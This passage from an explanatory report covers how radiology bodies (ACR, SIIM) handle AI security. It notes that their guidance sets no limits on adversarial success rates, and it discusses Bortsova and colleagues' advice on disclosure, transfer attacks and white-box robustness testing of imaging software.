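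Radiologists' organisations concentrate on general security. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) endorsed *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a white paper by Chen, Desjardins and colleagues (2025). According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it covers encryption, backups, firewalls and response teams. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine* adds that it recommends "monitoring for adversarial threats". Neither summary mentions a threshold for adversarial success rate.

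In May 2026, the American College of Radiology's council approved the college's first guidance on using AI in imaging (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*, 2026). Under the resolution text of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, practices should restrict access, keep logs, test software on local images before relying on it, and watch for declining accuracy. The text includes no adversarial test and no limit on adversarial success rates.

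It also encourages manufacturers to share summaries of their training data and, where regulation allows, the software's confidence scores. Doctors need this information to judge a product, but Bortsova and colleagues advise makers of security-critical systems to withhold details of their data, architecture and starting weights, because these help an attacker build a good substitute model. They would still publish the evaluation methods and describe the test datasets, because secrecy there would make it harder to ensure that the system is safe and performs well enough. They recommend secrecy only as an addition to explicit defences. Their retinal results support that caution, since an attacker who guessed the right public network needed no inside information.

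A practice could add adversarial images to its local tests, but it would rarely have the product's parameters. Without them, it could run only transfer attacks or, if the software shows scores, attacks such as Square Attack. A low transfer success rate would be weak evidence of robustness if the substitute model matched the product poorly, so the manufacturer has to run the white-box test.
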